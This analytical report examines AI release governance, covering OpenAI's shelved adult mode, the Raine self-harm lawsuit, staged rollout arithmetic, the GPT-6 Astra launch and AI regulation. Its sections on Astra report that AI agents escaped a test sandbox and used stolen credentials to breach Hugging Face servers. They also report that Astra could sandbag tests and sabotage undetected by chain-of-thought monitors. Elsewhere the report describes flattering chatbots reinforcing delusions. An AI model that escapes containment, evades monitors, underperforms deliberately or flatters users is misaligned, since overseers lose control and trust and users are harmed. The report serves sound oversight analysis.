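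Altman's October 2025 post promised to lift that ban. He defended the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Only hours before the post, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. After announcing the decision, it said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users.

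The Journal reported that Altman also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. If that report is accurate, OpenAI's plan fits the pattern at xAI more closely than Meta's refusal of parental controls does, because the plan has a reported link to usage. OpenAI's leaders planned to remove an existing mitigation, and they soon knew of the objections.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council, and all eight members opposed the plan. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

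Some employees shared these worries and added that users might become compulsive, seek ever more extreme material, or withdraw from real relationships. OpenAI planned to limit the risk by allowing only text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. The text-only limit would have ruled out altered photographs of real people, the main harm in the Grok case, but not emotional dependence, which can develop through text alone.

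The model was also hard to train. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

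OpenAI planned to keep children out with software that predicts a user's age. At one point it classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let about 12 million of them past the age check. Fewer would have had erotic conversations, since not every teenager would try. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

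The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. Both figures could be right. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 700 million of them adults, an overall error rate of 10% would mean that 12 million minors were classed as adults and 68 million adults were classed as minors. Nearly one adult in ten would then get the restricted version by mistake.

OpenAI can reduce either kind of error by changing how certain the software must be, but this increases the other kind unless OpenAI also improves the software itself. An adult stuck in the teenage version has a reason to complain and can prove their age, while a 15-year-old whom the software takes for 25 has no reason to complain. Complaints alone would therefore make the system look too strict even if it were giving millions of minors the adult version.

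The launch date slipped several times, and the reasons changed with it.

| Date | Plan for adult mode | Reason and who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Launch in December | Adults should have more freedom (Altman, publicly) |
| December 2025 | Launch in the first quarter of 2026 | Age prediction had to improve first (OpenAI, publicly) |
| Early March 2026 | Postponed with no new date | Other work mattered to more users (OpenAI, publicly) |
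| Late March 2026 | Shelved indefinitely | Long-term research should come first (OpenAI); too little gain for the risk (investors, according to two unnamed people) |

TechSpot reports that OpenAI confirmed the indefinite hold, again saying it needed to focus on other products. The company was closing its video app, Sora, the same week. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reports that by September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

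It is unclear which reason mattered most. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive, and the sequence of events fits that view. The council's unanimous opposition in January did not end the project, but OpenAI shelved it within weeks of a March delay that it had called temporary. That same week the company had told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. But the engineering problems were also unsolved, and OpenAI might have stopped for that reason alone.

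Commercial pressure can work against loosening restrictions as well as for it. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult mode. Business customers and a good reputation were worth more to the company than the extra users. A feature with the same dangers but a larger expected profit might have met less resistance.

### Tighter limits for teenagers

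While adult mode stayed on hold, OpenAI used age prediction to restrict access. In August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens to every user it detected as under 18, without requiring them to opt in. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Unlike a less warm default for everybody, the restriction leaves most adults alone, which answers much of Altman's complaint about restricting users who don't need protection. But it doesn't cover teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults.

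Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had worked with the Stanford psychiatrists on GPT-5, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT. In October 2026 it called the product an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The earlier comparison with GPT-4o had favoured GPT-5, so hostility to OpenAI is unlikely to explain the group's criticism. Like the tests of Meta's chatbots, this one doesn't show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

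### What the Raine family alleges

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in April 2025, accuse OpenAI of an earlier and more serious loosening. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged in their original complaint that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before his safety. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said he expected to prove to a jury that OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version to win the AI race.

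In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to claim more specifically that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm. In 2022 the company's guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss the subject. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024, shortly before it released GPT-4o, with an instruction to let users feel heard, point them to help and not break off the conversation. The family also alleges that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of fully prohibited subjects and told the model to take care in risky situations.

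The family argues that OpenAI did this to keep people talking. Its complaint states that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and that the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can check how the wording of its rules changed, but not why. The May 2024 instruction has an obvious benign purpose, since a person in crisis may need someone to keep listening and to suggest where to find help. It also prolongs the conversation, which is risky with a model whose safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. A company could adopt the instruction out of concern for users, usage, or both.

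The rise in Adam's use is weak evidence about the effect of the rules. Someone whose condition is getting worse may write more, and more often about self-harm, whatever the rules are. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o itself during those months. Testing the family's explanation would require knowing whether conversations about self-harm grew longer across many users after each rule change, which OpenAI would have the data to check.

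In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. He was under 18 and had no parental consent, and the company said he had got around its safeguards. It also said he had shown risk factors for suicide for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

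Those referrals matter, but they don't address the allegation about the rules. The family alleges that ChatGPT also discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it periodically suggested a crisis line but discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. A model that continues the conversation while repeatedly giving a crisis line number could produce both the referrals and the discussions of methods. OpenAI has admitted the weakness in long conversations, but not that it changed its rules to increase engagement.

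No court has decided the question. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 12 lawsuits, including the Raines' and one by Allan Brooks, to proceed together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and that Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. The judge also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. During the pause, no party could file a motion to force another to hand over evidence, although they still had to discuss unresolved requests in good faith. This set back the Raines because their claim depends on what people inside OpenAI intended.

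The engagement claim has since spread to other cases. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had made unfounded claims of safety and that its models' flattery and imitation of emotion served to increase engagement and dependence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December, the San Francisco group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reports that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

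## Whether staged release can resist pressure from within

A staged rollout is supposed to protect users even when a company is in a hurry. If a release is harmful, the harm should show up while few people have it, and the company can stop there. This works only if reports arrive before the rollout expands and someone can act on them over the objections of those who want to launch. OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed adult mode before any user had it, and the company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

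### Which harms early stages reveal

Staged release works best for releases like Grok's image editor, where a day's output from 1% of accounts would have exposed the problem. It works less well when harms are slower or rarer. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot with 100 million weekly users gets an update that increases the number of serious cases. People eventually report every case, and the company withdraws the update at the end of the week in which it receives its hundredth report. It can give the update to everyone at once, or to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The last three columns show how many people the update has harmed by the time the company withdraws it.

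| Extra serious cases | Delay before a report | Everyone at once | One-week stages | Six-week stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 100,000 users a week | None | 1,000 | 110 | 160 |
| 1 per 100,000 users a week | Five weeks | 6,000 | 5,110 | 660 |
| 1 per million users a week | None | 100 | 111 | 166 |

When reports are immediate and the harm is fairly common, one-week stages prevent 89% of the cases. When reports take five weeks to arrive, the stages prevent only 15%, because everybody has the update by the third week. The company also recognises the problem a week later than if it had released to everyone at once, because the first reports come from the few people in the first stage. Stages prevent no cases of the rarest harm, because the company needs a hundred reports before it acts and smaller groups take longer to produce them.

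Six-week stages restore most of the benefit for the slow harm, but they delay the full public release from week 3 to week 13. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a rollout this slow would still be under way when the next update was due. Five weeks is also optimistic, given that Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death.

Staged release does not help if the company looks only at usage when deciding whether to expand the release. An update that flatters people will raise the return rate among the first 1% of users, and again among the first 10%, so every stage gives the company another reason to continue.

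### How OpenAI staged Astra

The best-documented staged release of 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed because of what the model could do to computer systems. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI soon suspected that it was more capable than the models involved in the break-in.

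| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Condition it gave for going further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra; paused some internal work | Each activity had to meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | More evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs |
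| 28 August | Restarted a large run it had paused | New safety and security requirements, now in place |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | None beyond that judgement; release would be "soon" |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations | None published; paying customers would follow "in the coming days" |

The table draws on three OpenAI posts from 2026 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*) and on Axios for the last row. In August, OpenAI sacrificed weeks of training on its most important models, and it says the security work brought great cost and delay.

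In August OpenAI tied each restart to a safeguard, but once the model was ready in September, it tied wider access to a date. Its promise to add customers within days left no time to act on problems the first ones might report. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities first, then organisations in a programme called Daybreak Blue. It published no result that the testers had to produce before the others got access, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition for widening access was met. By 29 September the company had added an appendix to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

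OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that it planned to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses. Reducing interruptions is a fair aim, but OpenAI will hear complaints from legitimate users every day, while a criminal who finds a way past the safeguards will not report it.

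Vetted security teams are unlikely to misuse Astra, so their usage reveals little about what criminals would do with it. OpenAI therefore had to rely mainly on tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model itself, although OpenAI has further filters behind it.

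Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model whose capabilities had also drawn regulators' attention. Both companies limited access because of what outsiders might do with the models, so neither case shows whether a company would hold back a chatbot that people enjoy too much.

### Criteria that come before the results

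If staff decide what counts as a good result after seeing the numbers, they can nearly always find a reason to launch. A company should therefore write down its limits first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous models, does this in part. It defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Staff set scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a level. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it must work.

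The company weighs the scores with all the other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment". This is defensible because a test can be faulty, but it lets people who dislike a result look for faults in the test, and they will look less hard when the model passes.

The framework also left out the most important criterion for Critical models, which was what safeguards would be sufficient. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, 11 days after it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It was therefore deciding what would be safe enough when it already had a model that might need those safeguards. The standard it settled on may well have been strict, but outsiders have no earlier standard to compare it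 with.

The framework does not cover much of this report's subject. OpenAI tracks only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whose harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. Emotional dependence on a chatbot does not meet the second condition, because it builds up slowly and people can recover from it. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's categories on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, and left the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies. The persuasion category mostly concerned political influence, so keeping it would probably not have stopped that update. A separate framework that OpenAI (2026) wrote for its legal duties does cover "harmful manipulation".

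Companies can also write an exception into the criteria. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its own safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

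The last two conditions are useful, because a public admission is embarrassing and the rival's level sets a minimum. The condition about overall risk is weaker. If ten companies each made a change that raised the risk by 5%, and each judged 5% too small to matter, together they would raise it by 63%. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI justified the release by the strength of the safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

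Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitments to pause on its own that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument has some force for weapons and hacking, since an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. It has far less force for a chatbot that encourages delusions, because a company's users are no safer from its chatbot if a rival's is worse. Any company with a competitor can also make the argument at any time, whether a pause would be pointless or would save lives.

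### Advice and veto

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under the framework he can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". He or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group is to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible.

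A respected adviser can still stop a launch by persuading the person who decides, and OpenAI's leaders do sometimes cancel one, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But advisory group members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have a reason to save their objections for the worst cases, so the group is weakest when the evidence is uncertain and the commercial case for release is strong.

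The board of directors has the power closest to a veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision", but the framework does not require the board to approve a launch beforehand. If the board acts later, it has to withdraw a model that people already use, and the protests over GPT-4o showed how much harder that is than blocking a release.

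*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, questions whether the board is independent enough to use this power. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and by the site's count, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two who don't, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The site argues that the nine have a conflict between the foundation's mission and the interests of investors. The overlap doesn't show how any director would vote, and directors who know the company well may ask better questions. Still, largely the same people would have to weigh a delay's cost to investors and then overrule themselves on behalf of the public.

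Even a formal veto fails if staff can launch a model without asking for approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most capable models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later acknowledged it. Such a board would learn most at an early stage, though a small test in one country may have seemed too minor to need approval. A company can prevent unapproved launches by configuring its servers not to send users to a new model until the person with the veto has approved its release.

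A company can weaken its safety staff by reorganising them, without changing any rule. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a spokesperson denied OpenAI had disbanded the team and said that strong research leaders in each area report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. It also reports that when Jain's predecessor, Heidecke, left, research chief Mark Chen told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

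Chen is partly right. GPT-4o's flattery came from training, and a safety team that first saw the model a week before launch could only have objected to it. But safety staff who have spent months building a model with colleagues may find it harder to tell them to stop. A company needs safety staff inside its development teams and also a few who had no part in the work.

### Who has to prove what

Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025, testers who were uneasy about the model in effect had to prove that it was bad. The Preparedness Framework reverses this burden of proof for High and Critical models by allowing the advisory group to recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

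After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI applied the same principle to its internal work and added a deadline. Software monitors models that use tools during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless the teams conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the model did anything wrong. A chatbot company could use the same rule for reports of serious harm, with a deadline of a day or two.

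OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Over time, the extra computing and the false alarms create pressure to make staff justify keeping each safeguard, rather than justify removing it. The easiest defence is to treat any loosening of a safeguard as a new release that has to pass the same tests.

Pressure can also affect what counts as proof. OpenAI reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to check whether the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reported that this monitoring had become less reliable. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

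These findings come from tests in which staff told the model to hide. When left to itself, Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. In one test, the older model tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. But if a model can hide poor behaviour, all its good results are somewhat less convincing. OpenAI released Astra and said it would keep investigating. Six days later, it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that was just as relevant when it decided to release the model.

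### Who sees the incidents

Whoever approves a wider release needs to see what went wrong in the previous stage. OpenAI's framework requires reports on capabilities and safeguards before a launch, and commits the company to reviewing the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they don't work. It does not require a count of incidents before each expansion. Evidence can therefore stay in another department, as Allan Brooks's messages stayed with customer support.

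The Hugging Face incident exposed a similar gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. It has since widened the monitoring and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

METR's access is valuable because an outside investigator has no launch to protect, but OpenAI grants that access and can reduce it. On 12 September Altman publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. A dispute about three OpenAI staff soon came to include whether the company had kept this promise under pressure.

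### Staff who object

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report possible violations, and staff can request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. These rights do little good if employees think they will lose their jobs for using them.

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A week later, the three published their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies.

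Korbak writes on X that a manager told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that OpenAI was still making up its policies during the investigation and that he followed them as they stood. Wang says the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three also deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

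OpenAI disputes this. It said a thorough investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

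The main disagreement is whether the policies were clear at the time. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the rules on outside contact that applied that summer, which would reveal nothing private about the three. A company needs to protect sensitive information, including the large amount produced by an investigation into a break-in. But the letter's concern about the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will have fewer of them, and the evaluator will learn less.

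In an earlier case with the same difficulty, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she had opposed adult mode, according to KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't resolve either case, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either. A company that wants objections should therefore have someone outside the management line, such as a board committee, review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised one. This would protect honest critics, and also the company when the misconduct is real.

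### A sample gate

A release gate for the hypothetical chatbot could combine the five features. It would apply to any update that changes how the default model talks to people, whatever the company calls the update.

| Element | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Criteria | Staff sign them before the first A/B test. On 2,000 questions in which the user is mistaken, the new version agrees at most 5 percentage points more often than the old one. The share of users with confirmed early signs of serious harm rises by less than 20%. Both limits apply to the upper end of the error range. No gain in usage can offset a failure. |
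| Testers' objections | A written objection from a hands-on tester delays the first stage by five working days, while staff try to turn it into a measurable test. |
| Minimum observation time | Six weeks at 1% of users and six weeks at 10%. The clock restarts if the model changes. |
| Decision-maker | One named head of safety, whom a board committee appoints and whose pay doesn't depend on usage. The head of product may apply for an enlargement but can't approve one. |
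| Incident data | The decision-maker gets every serious report from support, investigations, the press and the courts, with the model version attached. |
| Automatic stop | Users return to the old version if early signs of harm pass the limit. They also return if reviewers confirm a severe failure and can't show within 24 hours that the old version fails just as often in the same conversation. |
| Override | Only the chief executive can order one, in writing, before the enlargement. The order names the failed criterion and gives the reasons. It goes to the board committee the same day, lapses after 14 days unless the committee confirms it, and becomes public within 90 days. |

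Other numbers could be chosen, but these are workable. If the early signs appear in 0.07% of users and reviewers check the flagged conversations, a harmless update would meet the 20% limit about 97% of the time after one week with a million users in each group. The company needs the remaining weeks because some harms develop slowly. Even 12 weeks would be too short for some of these, so the gate relies on early signs.

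The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have failed the first criterion before any customer saw it. If it had passed, the testers' objection would have given them five days to work out what felt wrong. The gate would also have stopped an equally flattering model that nobody complained about.

The main drawback is delay. A rival could ship two updates while this company tests one, and some of the delayed updates would have helped people during those 12 weeks. The decision-maker could allow shorter stages for changes that don't affect the model's manner, such as faster code suggestions. An urgent repair, such as a filter that blocks instructions for self-harm, should skip the stages and be tested afterwards.

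A chief executive determined to launch can still do so under this gate, but he has to sign for it, and the board committee has two weeks to decide whether it agrees. Changing the gate's criteria would be easier to hide than overriding it, so any change should need the committee's consent and apply only from the next update.

The company could also get around the gate without breaking any rule. Four updates in a row could each raise the early signs of harm by 15% and still pass the 20% limit if the tests were large enough, and together they would raise those signs by 75%. To catch this, the company also has to compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the model it was running a year earlier.

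## What regulators and courts add

A company can rewrite its own release gates, but it can't waive requirements that legislators, regulators or courts set. Those requirements can make the company report incidents to a public body and assess the risks of a change before going ahead, and they can make harm expensive. These are the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the company must do | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
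| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
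| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Report critical safety incidents; large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Report "serious incidents" | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
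| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Adopt a suicide-prevention protocol; report yearly how often the chatbot referred users to crisis services | Reports from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Yearly, and before changes with a critical impact on those risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
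| UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content, search services and pornography services | For shared and search content, assess the risk of illegal material | Before any significant change | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

### Which harms a company must report

The state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would miss nearly all the harm described in the earlier sections. California's list of critical safety incidents, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sets out, includes death or bodily injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same categories in New York, plus a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases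 catastrophic risk. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 63* explains that a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Suppose the flattering update from the earlier example sends an extra 1,000 people to hospital every week. Nobody has stolen the weights, and the model is doing what its developer trained it to do. Each admission follows a separate conversation, so together they aren't a single incident. Even if a lawyer argued that the release itself was the incident, California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Gradual psychological harm therefore falls outside the law, even when it ends in a death like Adam Raine's, unless a court interprets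 "loss of control" broadly enough to include a chatbot that disregards its safeguards.

Reports that do qualify require little detail. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the model version or the number of people using it, so a regulator with ten reports couldn't calculate a rate or identify the release responsible. California publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Members of the public can also file reports in New York and Illinois, which would let a user like Allan Brooks bypass the company's support desk, but a report about delusions would still fall outside the definition.

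The EU AI Act comes much closer. Its definition of a serious incident includes cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes a person's death or serious harm to their health. One victim is enough, and the harm need not be physical. A voluntary code of practice, endorsed by the European Commission, gives developers 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, including mental health. A hospital admission after weeks of reinforced delusions could therefore count. The developer must still accept that its model was involved, and the earlier cases show how long companies can dispute that. Milder effects, such as growing dependence or a lost friendship, would rarely count as serious harm to any one person, however many people they affected.

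Companion chatbot laws in California and New York address the risk of suicide but don't require operators to report suicides. California's SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. Such a report would include the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Raine, but not his death. The number of referrals could rise because a chatbot makes them more readily or because more of its users are in crisis. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but not incident reports. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day.

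Outside auditors could catch a company that ignores its own rules. Illinois requires an annual audit, while California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers will have to publish redacted versions of the audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But the audit checks compliance with a law about catastrophic risks, so a company could pass while its default chatbot grew steadily more manipulative.

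A federal arrangement will bring in auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors will start before they know what the standards are. The accord's effect on releases like GPT-4o's will depend on whether the standards cover how a company weighs usage against harm.

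### Grok and the duty to assess first

Incident reports come after the harm, but the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act require a company to assess the risks before it changes a service. X's release of an image editor to every account in December 2025 was an unusually clear test of that duty. X's safety teams had already warned about illegal sexual images, and an assessment would have taken little effort.

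X doesn't seem to have assessed Grok's risks for the EU. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built the chatbot into its network. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system and belonged in the reports either way, though the companies might argue that it is a separate service. If X could leave Grok out, any company could avoid reporting on its riskiest feature by putting it in a different subsidiary.

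The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second question is useful because it has a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on how many images were later counted. On 3 December, more than ten months later, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided.

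The Commission took about 19 months to fine the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. It opened proceedings in October 2024 and issued the fine in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). At that pace, the Grok decision would come in late August 2027. A company that ships five major updates a year would release about eight in those 19 months.

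In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom moved faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. In February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, so it didn't have to rely only on what X handed over. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including the duty to assess the risk of such content. It had stopped pursuing the duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography, without making findings on them, but said it might return to them. It hadn't issued any provisional findings and planned another update before the end of the year.

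The investigation did lead to one fix, though it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances accounts without age verification could see pornography that X had put behind an age gate, and X corrected this immediately. The argument for narrowing the investigation is that it may then finish sooner. Delay matters because a penalty that comes two years late has little influence on a company's current release decisions.

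The Online Safety Act also covers standalone chatbots less fully than it covers Grok on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the law doesn't cover a chatbot at all if people talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate Grok's pictures because users shared them on X, but it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Even when a chatbot can search the web, the illegal-content and child-safety duties generally don't cover private answers it writes without searching. Those duties probably wouldn't cover most of the conversations in which ChatGPT reinforced delusions.

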